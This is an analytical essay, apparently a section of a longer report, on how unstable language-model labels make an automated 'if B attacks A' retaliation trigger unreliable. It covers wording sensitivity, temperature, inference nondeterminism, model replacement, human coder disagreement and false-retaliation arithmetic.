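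Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to pick one meaning in order to be useful. A trigger that must return "met" or "not met" requires that choice. A's government can define "attack" itself, so that officials choose the meaning and can answer for it, or leave the choice to the model when the first doubtful incident occurs. Diplomats sometimes leave a word open so that states with different interests can all sign. A's allies might accept "if B attacks A" only because each reads it in its own way, and the model's first verdict would then expose their disagreement.

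### Four conditions for one drone

A's government could write the trigger condition in any of these ways:

| Condition | Is it met if B really lost the link? | What it leaves the model to settle |
|---|---|---|
| "If B attacks A" | It depends on the meaning of "attacks" | The meaning, the amount of damage and whether intent matters |
| "If B commits a hostile act against A" | Probably, on the American pocket card's wording | Whether to use that military definition or the everyday sense of "hostile" |
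| "If B uses armed force against A" | Disputed | Whether a country "uses" a weapon that it no longer controls |
| "If B attacks A. An attack is a deliberate use of armed force by B that damages property or injures people in A. Damage by a weapon outside B's control is not an attack." | No | Whether B's story is true |

The conditions have different meanings, so a model that gives them different labels isn't necessarily unstable. But the result, which might be a war, could easily surprise someone who treats "attacks" and "uses armed force against" as synonyms.

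The event-coding results favour the fourth condition, since definitions made small models more accurate on average. They also suggest where it could fail. Its last sentence is an exclusion, like the one about the elephant, and for the relay the verdict depends on that sentence. A model that skipped it and went by its general idea of an attack might retaliate for a malfunction. A model that applied it faithfully would still have to decide whether to believe B. (A condition built only from facts that A can observe would avoid that question, at a price that a later section considers.)

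The evidence doesn't show which of the four conditions would give the steadiest verdicts in a current model. A longer condition leaves less to interpretation but has more parts whose order could matter. In PLOVER, the fullest codebook was somewhat less sensitive to order than the short definitions, which is mildly encouraging. The studies also don't show whether a model would tend to answer "met" in unclear cases. The insurance results support asking one plain question and testing it with the two answers in both orders.

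An experimenter could test whether a model applies the fourth condition's definition by changing only the term it defines, from "attack" to "hostile act", "use of armed force" or a placeholder such as CONDITION_1. The label should stay the same. The experimenter would then restore "attack" and rewrite the definition's last two sentences so that damage by a weapon outside B's control counts. If the report establishes as fact that the link was lost, the label should now change from "not met" to "met". A model that changed its label for the new terms but not for the new definition would be responding to the word "attack" rather than to the definition A's government wrote.

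## Asking again and changing the model

Suppose A's government has settled the wording of the incident report, the names in it, the definition of "attack" and the question. The model can still output "met" on one run and "not met" on the next, because the software may pick words at random and the computer's rounding can differ between runs. The label can also change when A replaces the model. Most of the evidence comes from studies where models answer legal questions or choose the better of two answers, so it bears less directly on the label "attack" than the event-coding studies do.

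### What temperature does

A language model gives every possible next word a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of word i, T is the temperature and the sum runs over all the words. With two possible answers, this becomes the formula used earlier for the relay. Changing the temperature from 1 to T therefore raises the odds of "met" to the power 1/T. If "met" has a probability of 0.6 at a temperature of 1, its odds are 1.5 to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds are 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, which is a probability of 0.69.

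| Temperature | "Met" starts at 0.6 | "Met" starts at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | Over 0.999 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 1 |

At a temperature of 0, the model returns "met" every time for both incidents, even though it is still nearly tied on one of them. An operator who saw a hundred identical verdicts could not tell whether the model had strongly or barely favoured "met".

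Lowering the temperature can also reduce the variation that comes from sampling while increasing the variation that comes from wording. Feng and colleagues give formulas for a simple case in which the total variation doesn't change. Two equally common wordings push a model equally far in opposite directions. If each of two runs uses a wording picked at random, the runs disagree half the time at every temperature. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a similar lack of effect for two Qwen3 models that judged pairs of answers. On hard items, the smaller model's instability score was 0.379 at temperatures of both 0.1 and 0.9, so random sampling probably contributed little to it.

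An operator could look for close verdicts by reading the probabilities the model assigns to each answer, but not every provider supplies them. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) reports that OpenAI returns none for its low-cost model GPT-6 Luna when the model reasons before answering, and that Anthropic returns none at all. The probabilities can also be misleadingly extreme. When Luna judged which of two political parties was further to the right, 74% of its probabilities were below 1% or above 99%, compared with 16% for the open model Qwen3.8-27B. Without usable probabilities, the operator has to run the prompt many times at a temperature above 0 to see whether the verdict was close.

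### Why labels can change at temperature 0

Hosted models often produce different text from the same prompt even at a temperature of 0, when the software no longer picks words at random. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. For example, a program that starts with 10²⁰, adds 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because rounding loses the 0.1, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ before adding 0.1.

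Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why the order changes from one request to the next. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the software may add numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. The same report about the relay could therefore get slightly different scores at quiet and busy times. A peacetime test might not reproduce the server load of a crisis.

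To measure the effect, the company asked a large Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. It got 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). After that, 992 of the 1,000 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With modified software that keeps the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the modified software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running models on servers, has since built on this fix.

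Researchers disagree about the cause. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute the variation to rounding combined with the unpredictable order in which a chip's parallel calculations finish. Thinking Machines Lab replies that the calculations a model uses to produce text give identical results if the batch is identical, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also treats the parallel-processing explanation as incomplete. If Thinking Machines Lab is right, A could run the model on its own computer, one request at a time, and expect the same label each time. Fixing the seed of the random number generator, a common precaution, would not be enough, because the seed controls only the random choice of words. Moving the model to a different type of chip could still change the label, since Yuan and colleagues found differences between chips even at a temperature of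 0.

Rounding should rarely matter for a one-word verdict, but Yuan and colleagues print one case in which it changed the model's next word. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap between the two scores, d in the notation used for the relay, fell from about 0.12 to just below zero. A shift of that size would reverse a verdict of "met" at d = 0.1 but not at d = 0.2. The example comes from two runs that diverged, so the shift may not be typical. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which examined token probabilities on several types of chip, likewise concludes that these numerical effects matter less for short answers and for models whose probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

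### Reasoning before the verdict

When a model writes several pages of reasoning before its verdict, small differences have many more chances to change a word, and everything after that word may then change too. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at a temperature of 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The accuracy of a DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion parameters on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 combinations, compared with 1.71 for a Qwen model of the same size that reasons only briefly. On a second set of mathematics problems, the two figures were 1.04 and 0.83, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the test. More precise arithmetic removed nearly all of the variation.

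Above a temperature of 0, the random choices made during the reasoning usually matter more than rounding. Suppose that in 60% of runs on the relay report, the model reasons that a lost control link is irrelevant, and then answers "met" with a probability of 99%. In the other 40% it reasons that an attack requires intent, and answers "met" with a probability of 1%. The overall probability of "met" is

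0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598

In any single run, the probability of the final word is 99% or 1%. An operator who saw that probability would think the case was clear, even though chance had settled the verdict several paragraphs earlier in the model's output.

Setting the temperature to 0 would produce one repeatable line of reasoning, but it might not lead to the verdict that most of these runs reach. The software would choose the most likely next word at each step, and a likely opening phrase can lead to the less common conclusion.

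It isn't clear whether reasoning makes verdicts less stable overall. Feng and colleagues found that reasoning increased the variation between runs when models judged pairs of answers. An experiment with legal questions gives weak evidence of the opposite.

### Five hundred legal questions

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 cases in which a three-judge panel of a US federal appeals court had split two to one. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names so that other models would be less likely to recognise it. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme then asked three models which party should win, putting each case to each model 20 times with identical text and a temperature of 0. They called a model unstable on a case if its 20 answers were not all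 the same.

| Model | Questions with unstable answers |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% |

These rates are higher than the chance that two runs disagree. If a model gives the less common answer 5% of the time, two runs will disagree in 9.5% of cases, but 20 runs have a 64% chance of including both answers. GPT-4o and Gemini had many questions on which only one or two answers differed. Even a rare reversal could matter for a trigger, because the agent acts on a single run.

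The o1 model reasons at length, and its temperature is fixed at 1. It was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it answered (28%). Blair-Stanek and Van Durme put the probability that it was more stable than GPT-4o at 96%, even though GPT-4o had the advantage of a temperature of 0. They don't know why. GPT-4o also reasoned step by step, as the prompt asked, so the comparison is between two styles of reasoning.

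A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers that one model had given to the same question, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how they weighed the arguments. In one case, all three models gave inconsistent answers about whether a limit on commercial speech was "no more extensive than is necessary". The answers that upheld the limit found that it met this standard, and those that struck it down found that it did not. The "scale and effects" test for an armed attack leaves similar room for judgment. If a model labelled the relay strike "met" one day and "not met" the next, A's lawyers might find both explanations sound.

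Other experiments found much steadier verdicts. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), 12 models judged the same material five times at a temperature of 0, and agreement between runs never fell below 95.5%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference. The most likely reason for the contrast is that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used harder cases, chosen because judges had disagreed on them, though the two studies also measure stability differently.

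*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) also found that the instability was concentrated in a minority of cases. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question, at a temperature of 1. On average, about 14% of the verdicts on a question differed from the majority verdict. The median was only 4% or 6%, depending on the model, and each model was unanimous on at least eight questions. But on another eight, more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the majority. Some of this variation came from the order of the two answers, which Yagubyan shuffled between runs. Lowering the temperature to 0 reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it.

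An operator could therefore see little variation when testing a trigger on a mixed set of incidents, even though its results are almost random on incidents such as the relay. The legal study covers models from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated it on the leading models of 2026.

### Advice in a crisis over Taiwan

The crisis simulation by Shrivastava and colleagues scored free-text advice rather than labels, but its scenario is closer to the drone incident. Five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) advised an American president during a confrontation with China in the Taiwan Strait.

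To compare two recommendations, the experimenters used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. It represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, then matches each word with the most similar one in the other text. The inconsistency score is one minus the BERTScore, so identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones score about 1. On trial texts, replacing words with synonyms gave an average of 0.08, rearranging the sentences gave 0.17 and changing the meaning gave 0.37. The experimenters treated 0.25 or more as a sign that the meaning differed.

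At a temperature of 1, all five models scored well above the level that rephrasing alone would produce. In one pair of GPT-4 answers, which scored 0.73, the first advised withdrawing a destroyer for repairs and sending no more personnel for the time being. The second advised spending $200 million on automated defences and letting crews use flares and sound cannons against Chinese vessels. The four OpenAI models' scores fell as the temperature fell, but even at a temperature of 0.2 they indicated some difference in meaning.

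The study's detailed results are weaker than its headline finding, mentioned earlier, that equivalent rewordings can cause more inconsistency than sampling. When the experimenters gave the OpenAI models 20 equivalent versions of the prompt at a temperature of 0, the answers varied about as much as answers to one fixed prompt at a temperature of 0.2, except for GPT-4's, which varied less. All four models varied much less than they did at a temperature of 1. The variation reached the level seen at 0.6 or 0.8 only when the experimenters changed the crisis, the model's role or the country making the decision.

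In a second stage of the simulation, one of the American ships misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The models' advice then became more consistent, perhaps because a specific incident leaves fewer reasonable responses than a general crisis does. A choice between "met" and "not met" allows only two answers, so these scores probably overstate how often a label would change. Replacing the countries' names with colours made no significant difference to how much most models' advice varied. This doesn't conflict with the country-swap studies, because it doesn't measure which side the advice favoured.

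### Different models, same report

If A's ministry sent the relay report to three models, they might disagree. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 reached the same legal conclusion 79% of the time, GPT-4o and Gemini 72%, and Gemini and Claude 70%. All three agreed with one another more than with the courts, whose decisions they matched 46% to 54% of the time. This may be because the summaries made one side look stronger than it had in court, or because the models had similar training.

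The models also gave unstable answers to mostly different questions. Only 24 of the 500 questions produced unstable answers from all three models, compared with the 11 or 12 expected by chance, and the correlation between any two models' stability across questions was weak (0.12 to 0.18). If A tested its trigger on hundreds of incidents and listed the ones on which the model gave unstable answers, then on these figures most of that list would not help predict which incidents would produce unstable answers from a different model.

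Models from the same company can disagree almost as much. GPT-4.1-mini is a newer model than GPT-4o-mini, and Yagubyan found that it was no more or less consistent with itself. Yet the two models' majority verdicts matched on only 76% of the questions. An operator who switched from the older to the newer and checked only whether repeated runs agreed would have seen no change, although about a quarter of the verdicts were different. (Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality, so the share would be lower for clear cases.)

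*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) describes a computer security study in which three models each sorted 6,639 reports of security flaws and harms involving AI into 20 categories or marked them as out of scope. Human reviewers who checked the labels judged 93% correct in the best categories and 13% in the worst. Accuracy was lowest where a category's definition overlapped with its neighbours'. A faked video that spreads political lies, for example, fits three categories equally well. "Attack", "use of force" and "hostile act" overlap in much the same way.

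In that study, the classifier behind the 2026 ranking never used the label "out of scope", although about 38% of the reports in the human-checked set belonged there. A leading model labelled about half of those reports correctly. A retaliation trigger with the same fault as the first classifier would never return "not met", so it would retaliate for every incident it received.

Lambros and Wilson nevertheless conclude that the choice of classifier hardly matters for ranking categories of risk. The classifier's ranking correlated at 0.918 with the ranking from human labels, and the other models did not clearly improve on it. Statistical corrections can deal with errors on individual reports when the goal is a total over thousands of them, but they don't help a committed agent that acts on a single report.

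Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether two models would give the same labels, as it was with the two orders of the codebook. Denney and DiGiuseppe had three systems sort 37,709 terrorist incidents into nine types of attack. JEV, a commercial classifier released in September 2026, was more accurate than both GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B. But two models that are each right about 80% of incidents could agree on every one or disagree on as many as 40%, depending on whether they make the same mistakes.

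### When the model is replaced

A retaliation commitment might have to last for decades, but a language model seldom stays in service for more than a few years. The company that hosts it may retire it or update it, sometimes under the same product name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early measurement of such changes. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions, partly because the later version was less likely to follow instructions to reason step by step.

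Telling primes from composites is a very different task from judging whether an event was an attack. Many hosted models also now carry dated version names, so an operator can at least see which version is in use. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recorded the exact versions they tested but warn that they cannot guarantee anyone could reproduce their results, because development continues out of public view. Once a provider has withdrawn a version, the operator can't rerun its old tests on that version to see which verdicts have changed. No published study appears to have tracked the label "attack" across successive versions of a model.

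When A replaces the model, the set of incidents that lead to retaliation changes, even though the trigger condition may still read "if B attacks A". Feng and colleagues define an automated judge by its full configuration, which includes the model version, the instructions, the sampling settings, the server and the software that reads the answer. A trigger needs to be defined the same way, because changing any of these can change whether the relay counts as an attack.

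Replacing the model can change A's commitment even when the wording of the condition stays the same. In clear cases, the wording seems to settle what the condition is, and a new model only applies it better or worse. If the old model returned "not met" for the bombed city and the new one returns "met", the upgrade has corrected a mistake and the commitment is unchanged. But the wording doesn't determine whether the relay strike was an attack, so there is no correct answer. If the old model always returned "met" for such incidents and the new one never does, A has stopped threatening retaliation for them, whether or not anyone intended that. The new model may also have acquired a preference between countries in post-training that the old one lacked.

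Courts also change their reading of old laws when new judges arrive, but judges normally publish their reasons, so other people can see the change and argue about it. A model upgrade can alter hundreds of hypothetical verdicts without producing any record of them. Both governments might be unaware that the condition had changed until an incident tested it.

Replacing the model also affects how binding the commitment is. If A's government can't cancel the trigger but can choose the model, it could escape an inconvenient threat by installing a model that rarely returns "met", or widen the threat by installing one that often does. To bind A, the commitment would therefore have to cover the model as well as the sentence. Keeping the original model permanently would prevent this, but that model would then have to judge incidents involving weapons, treaties and perhaps countries that did not exist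 when its training ended.

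## How far human coders and lawyers disagree

Suppose A's government shows the relay report to ten of its lawyers, and six answer "met" while four answer "not met". It then runs a language model on the same report ten times and gets the same split. The model's variation partly reflects the vagueness of the word "attack", since people who code reports of violence also disagree, and models tend to disagree about the same reports that people do. But ten lawyers splitting six to four is different from one lawyer answering "met" on six days and "not met" on the other four, and most of the human evidence doesn't distinguish between the two.

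### Similar reports with opposite labels

The Pakistani codebook mentioned earlier comes from BFRS, a dataset that Bueno de Mesquita, Fair and colleagues (2015) introduced. It covers 28,731 incidents of political violence between 1988 and 2011. Coders read newspaper reports, briefly summarized each incident and recorded the type of violence. Halterman and Keith later arranged these types into 12 categories for testing models.

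Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, used BFRS to investigate why models' labels differ from the coders'. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label 573 summaries, found the categories with the worst errors and read five to ten affected reports for each kind of error. They attributed the disagreement to the model if the written rules clearly supported the coders' label, and to the human labels if the rules supported the model's label or coders had labelled similar reports differently. In other cases, the rules were incomplete or contradictory, or only a new rule could settle which label was right.

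Of the incidents that coders had labelled as government attacks on civilians, the model gave only 46% the same label. It labelled another 24% as government attacks on "nonstate combatants", meaning militants. Tai and Li attribute this mainly to the human labels and print six reports as evidence. Each describes security forces destroying hideouts or houses of militants or outlaws, and mentions no casualties or exchange of fire. The coders labelled three as attacks on civilians, including one in which police destroyed four hideouts of a Pakistani Taliban commander. They labelled the other three as attacks on combatants, including one in which helicopter gunships destroyed at least three militant hideouts. The model labelled all six as attacks on combatants.

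The coders may have been more consistent than they appear. All three reports they labelled as attacks on combatants involve aircraft, while the other three seem to involve only ground forces. Random labels would divide the six reports this neatly one time in ten. Perhaps the coders regarded air strikes as combat and demolitions as punishment of the residents, but didn't write that rule down. A's officials could likewise share an unwritten understanding of "attack", which a model given only the written condition would lack.

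The category closest to "if B attacks A", "attack on state", produced much less disagreement. When Tai and Li repeated the test with Gemma-4-31B, the model identified 96 of the 100 reports that coders had given that label, compared with 42% of the government attacks on civilians. Most of those 100 reports were probably clear cases, so the result is weak evidence about how a model would judge an unclear one, such as a stray drone. It does show that people and models can agree very well on a category with "attack" in its name.

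Some disagreements came from the codebook. It defined assassination as deliberate targeting, but a later sentence applied the label to any body found with bullet wounds. Llama labelled nine assassinations "other", and Gemma did the same for eight of them. Tai and Li rewrote the entries for "assassination" and "other", and on new reports Llama's F1 for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54.

### People and models with the same instructions

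*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* makes the broadest comparison, covering 14 political science studies. It takes 100 texts from each and asks a yes-or-no question about every text, such as whether a speech treats climate change as a security threat. Thirteen models and three PhD students, who also wrote the paper, used the same codebooks. The students did not train together or discuss difficult cases, because the models could not have learned from such discussions.

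The main measure was Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In the seven studies where the students agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven studies, the students' alpha was 0.28, and the same 12 models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. "Equivalence" here means that these figures are comparable, which is a looser claim than a statistical test showing that any difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. The students were also untrained, so they are an easier standard to match than an experienced coding team.

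The models also tended to disagree about the texts that divided people. In the seven more reliable studies, two randomly chosen models gave different labels 7.5% of the time when the students were unanimous and 25% of the time when they were split. Subject experts showed a similar pattern in two of the studies. Pairs of experts gave the same label 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most, but only 60% of the time on the texts where the models were most divided, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

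Human coders also disagreed for reasons other than vagueness. Paid online workers labelled the same texts as the experts. Pairs of workers agreed only 60% of the time even on the easy texts, perhaps because they paid less attention than the experts did.

The most useful result for someone drafting a trigger condition comes from a study of advice to American presidents during Cold War crises, in which three students judged whether texts discussed the adversary's domestic politics. When the researchers added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, the students' agreement (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the students, but two small ones did worse with the longer instructions.

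The researchers ran a separate check on 100 BFRS summaries, using all 12 categories, including "attack on state". The students' agreement with the original labels averaged an alpha of 0.46, compared with 0.64 for GPT-5.5 and 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6. The models may have followed the long codebook more closely. Some BFRS labels may also have been in their training data, since researchers have used the dataset for years. When the students chose three different categories for a summary, two models picked at random disagreed 38% of the time, compared with 24% for the other summaries.

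### What training adds

Trained coders would be a better standard of comparison. A separate team independently coded incidents for BFRS as a check, but the public data contain only one label per incident, so other researchers can't calculate how often two trained coders agree about an "attack on state".

Agreement on other political texts gives a rough idea of how far human coders disagree, and *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports two figures. Six expert coders who sorted sentences from British party manifestos into economic policy, social policy or neither had an average alpha of 0.45. Four coders who looked for nostalgia in European manifestos reached 0.56. Neither task involves violence, and deciding whether bombers have destroyed a city is presumably easier than recognising nostalgia.

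Training can raise these figures considerably. Tai and Li describe a project on how European leaders claim credit for summit decisions, in which coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and codebook revision. When other people later applied the published codebook without that training, alpha was about 0.43. Some of the first team's agreement seems to have depended on shared habits that the codebook didn't record. Even if A's lawyers always agreed about practice incidents, A would still need to check whether an outsider with only the written condition would reach the same verdicts.

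### Where the lawyers divide

Governments also agree about the clear cases of cyber operations. According to Schmitt and Pakkam, no state denies that an operation that substantially injures people or extensively damages property is a use of force. Governments disagree about operations that cause no physical damage, such as B's hackers shutting down A's banks for a week. Norway says that digital sabotage of a country's banking system may be a use of force. The Netherlands and Denmark say only that they cannot rule this out if the economic harm is serious enough. France accepts that an operation against a country's economy could, in some circumstances, even be an armed attack.

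In the *Tallinn Manual*, an influential guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, experts agreed that a use of force need not directly cause physical damage. They relied on the *Nicaragua* judgment, which treated arming and training guerrillas as a use of force. They could not say exactly what counts as a use of force, so they listed factors that governments would probably consider, such as how severe, immediate and invasive the operation was and whether it had a military character. Only severity can settle the question by itself. Governments have since picked different factors from the list, and some have added their own.

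How A may respond depends on the dispute described earlier over whether every use of force is an armed attack. If the shutdown of the banks was a use of force, then under the American view A could respond with necessary and proportionate force. Under the prevailing view, A could do so only if the shutdown was also grave enough to be an armed attack.

| | Can an operation without physical damage be a use of force? | Is every use of force an armed attack? |
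|---|---|---|
| United States | Its usual examples involve death, injury or significant destruction | Yes |
| Tallinn Manual experts | Yes, depending on several factors | No |
| France | Yes, and sometimes an armed attack | No |
| Netherlands | Not ruled out, if the economic impact is very serious | No |
| Denmark | Not ruled out, if the economic damage is significant | No |

The governments disagree, but each has a published position. Another country's leaders could read the American one and work out how Washington would classify an operation, though only roughly, because these positions leave each case to be judged on its facts. A government can also hold the same principle for decades and apply it inconsistently. When hostile cyber operations, mostly from Russian territory, hit Estonia in 2007, government lawyers had no ready answer to whether this was an armed attack that would allow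 NATO's members to defend Estonia collectively.

### Disagreeing with others and with oneself

Researchers who study coding describe the two situations in the opening example as matters of reproducibility, which is agreement between different coders, and stability, which is a coder's agreement with their own earlier labels. They measure stability by giving a coder the same items again later. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) takes both terms from the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff.

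Nearly all the human evidence so far concerns reproducibility. The three students never labelled a text twice under the same codebook, and each government has published only one position. The BFRS labels are harder to interpret because the opposite labels for the six reports could have come either from two coders with different but consistent rules or from one inconsistent coder.

The same gap affects the earlier legal experiment on cases that had split a panel of judges. The model gave different answers when asked about the same case more than once, but each judge voted only once, so nobody knows how many judges would have changed their vote if they had heard the case again.

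*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* directly measured the stability of models' labels. Seven open models labelled each text ten times at a temperature of 1, and also under 64 prompts that included or left out each of six components, such as the definition and the classification rules. The table separates texts on which the three students agreed from texts on which they disagreed. The figures for repeated runs cover all 14 studies, and the figures for different prompts cover the seven more reliable ones.

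| Model | Label changed at least once in ten runs: students agreed | Students split | Two random prompts disagreed: students agreed | Students split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 11.2% | 40.6% | 4.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.1% | 30.8% | 8.4% | 18.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 15.0% | 18.6% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.0% | 6.0% | 3.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1% | 3.3% | 7.2% | 13.7% |
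| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9% | 2.0% | 5.8% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0% | 1.9% | 5.3% | 16.1% |

GPT-OSS changed its label on 40.6% of the texts that split the students, while the larger Gemma model did so on only 2%. If vagueness alone made labels unstable, all seven models should have had similar rates. Vagueness helps predict which texts some models will label inconsistently, but how often they do so depends heavily on the model. Vagueness is therefore a poor excuse for a trigger that gives different verdicts on identical reports, since another model can give the same vague text the same label almost every time.

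That Gemma model was much less consistent when the prompt changed. Some of this variation is legitimate, because a prompt without the classification rules is vaguer than one with them. That reason doesn't apply to the reversed codebook entries described earlier, which changed about a fifth of small models' labels even though every definition stayed the same.

People may be just as inconsistent as language models, but the available retests are small and concern other subjects. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of texts on a five-point scale and later rated some of the pairs again in reverse order. Their ratings changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points, as if one rating in every three to five had changed by one point. Different annotators' ratings of the same pairs were only moderately correlated on meaning (0.45) and overall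 (0.47). The annotators seem to disagree with one another but to be fairly consistent individually, although the two measures are not directly comparable.

Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, found less consistency in one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment does in the story. When the expert repeated the task months later, the divisions fell in much the same places but the labels differed. The new labels followed a similar sequence, shifted one step earlier or later. Because this result comes from one reader of ancient myths, it is weak evidence about how a panel of military lawyers would behave.

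A person who is retested may remember the first answer and repeat it, or may have a good reason to change it after learning from practice. Retests of models usually avoid this problem because a model normally starts each run with no memory of the last one.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) cites surveys from the 1980s in which small changes to a question's wording shifted people's answers even though the intended meaning stayed the same. In the paper's own test of a model, rearranging a prompt's clauses changed the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. But the surveys asked people for their own answers, not for a judgment about a report under a written rule. The volunteers in the headline study described earlier, who also reacted to a negative verb, had a task closer to that kind of judgment, but they were rating how misleading headlines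 were.

It isn't clear whether anyone has given the same coders the same reports of violence twice, or reworded the reports between sessions. Without such a test, we can't say that a model is less consistent than the officials it would replace. A's government could start by showing its ten lawyers the relay report again after three months, mixed in with other incidents and with "drone" changed to "unmanned aircraft".

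## What unstable labels do to a committed agent

Two probabilities describe how well a trigger works. The detection rate, R, is the probability that it fires after an attack. The false retaliation rate, F, is the probability that it fires after an incident that was not an attack. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) defines nearly the same quantities for an alliance whose members vote on whether to retaliate. Nobody appears to have measured R or F for a language model that decides whether B attacked A, so the values below are all invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

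Both rates are averages over repeated runs and over the possible wordings of a report. If a patrol from B strays across the border and the model returns "met" for one in fifty of the ways A's officials might describe it, F for that incident is 2%. This is true even at temperature 0, when the label for any single text hardly varies.

Random flips do much more damage to F than to R. Take a trigger with R = 0.9 and F = 0.02, and let variations in wording flip 5% of its labels in either direction:

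R = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

F = 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.068

The detection rate falls slightly, but the false retaliation rate more than triples. Nearly all harmless incidents start with the correct label, so nearly every flip among them produces a false retaliation. Neutral edits flipped about 5% of labels in the Nigerian reports, but applying that rate to every incident probably overstates how often a trigger's labels would flip, because most of the incidents it classified would be clear cases.

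### How false retaliation accumulates

An F of 1% sounds low, but a committed agent might read reports about a tense border for years. If its errors are independent, the probability that it gets through 100 harmless incidents without firing is 0.99^100, or 37%. The probability of at least one false retaliation is therefore

1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63

| F per incident | Chance of at least one false retaliation in 100 incidents |
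|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 2% | 87% |
| 5% | 99% |

To keep the risk at 5%, A would need a trigger that errs about once in 2,000 harmless incidents. That would be hard to show, because A would have to run the trigger on about 5,800 harmless reports without an error to be 95% confident that F was that low.

Random sampling adds a risk when the same kind of incident keeps happening. Suppose a fishing boat from B drifts into A's waters every week, and the model, at a temperature of 1, has a 1% chance of returning "met" each time. A then has a 41% chance of retaliating over one of them within a year, possibly after dozens of verdicts that such boats are harmless. A human official would normally treat those earlier verdicts as precedents, but the model would have them only if the operator put them in the prompt.

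### When attacks are rare

The share of retaliations that respond to a real attack depends on how common attacks are. Suppose R = 0.9, F = 0.02, and one incident in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 incidents, 100 are attacks, and the trigger fires on 90 of them. It also fires on 2% of the other 99,900, which is 1,998 incidents. Only 90 of the 2,088 firings, or 4.3%, respond to a real attack.

In general, if a is the share of incidents that are attacks,

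P(attack given that the trigger fires) = aR / (aR + (1 − a)F)

During a war, when perhaps one incident in ten is an attack, 83% of the same trigger's firings would be correct. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless incidents, 98% would be correct. An operator who relied on that test would badly misjudge how the trigger would perform in peacetime, when F would have to be below about 0.09% for half its firings to be genuine.

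Doctors use screening tests with similar error rates because a second test follows a positive result, but a committed agent acts on the first.

### Errors that come together

The 63% figure assumes that errors on different incidents are independent, which isn't true when the reports share wording. For example, A's ministry might open every report with the phrase "hostile incursion", or the reports might all come from one news agency with its own house style.

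Suppose the ministry's style has a 10% chance of giving the model an F of 10%, and a 90% chance of causing no errors. The average F is still 1%, but over 100 incidents all reported in that style, the chance of any false retaliation is now about 10%. If the style does cause errors, A should expect about ten false retaliations.

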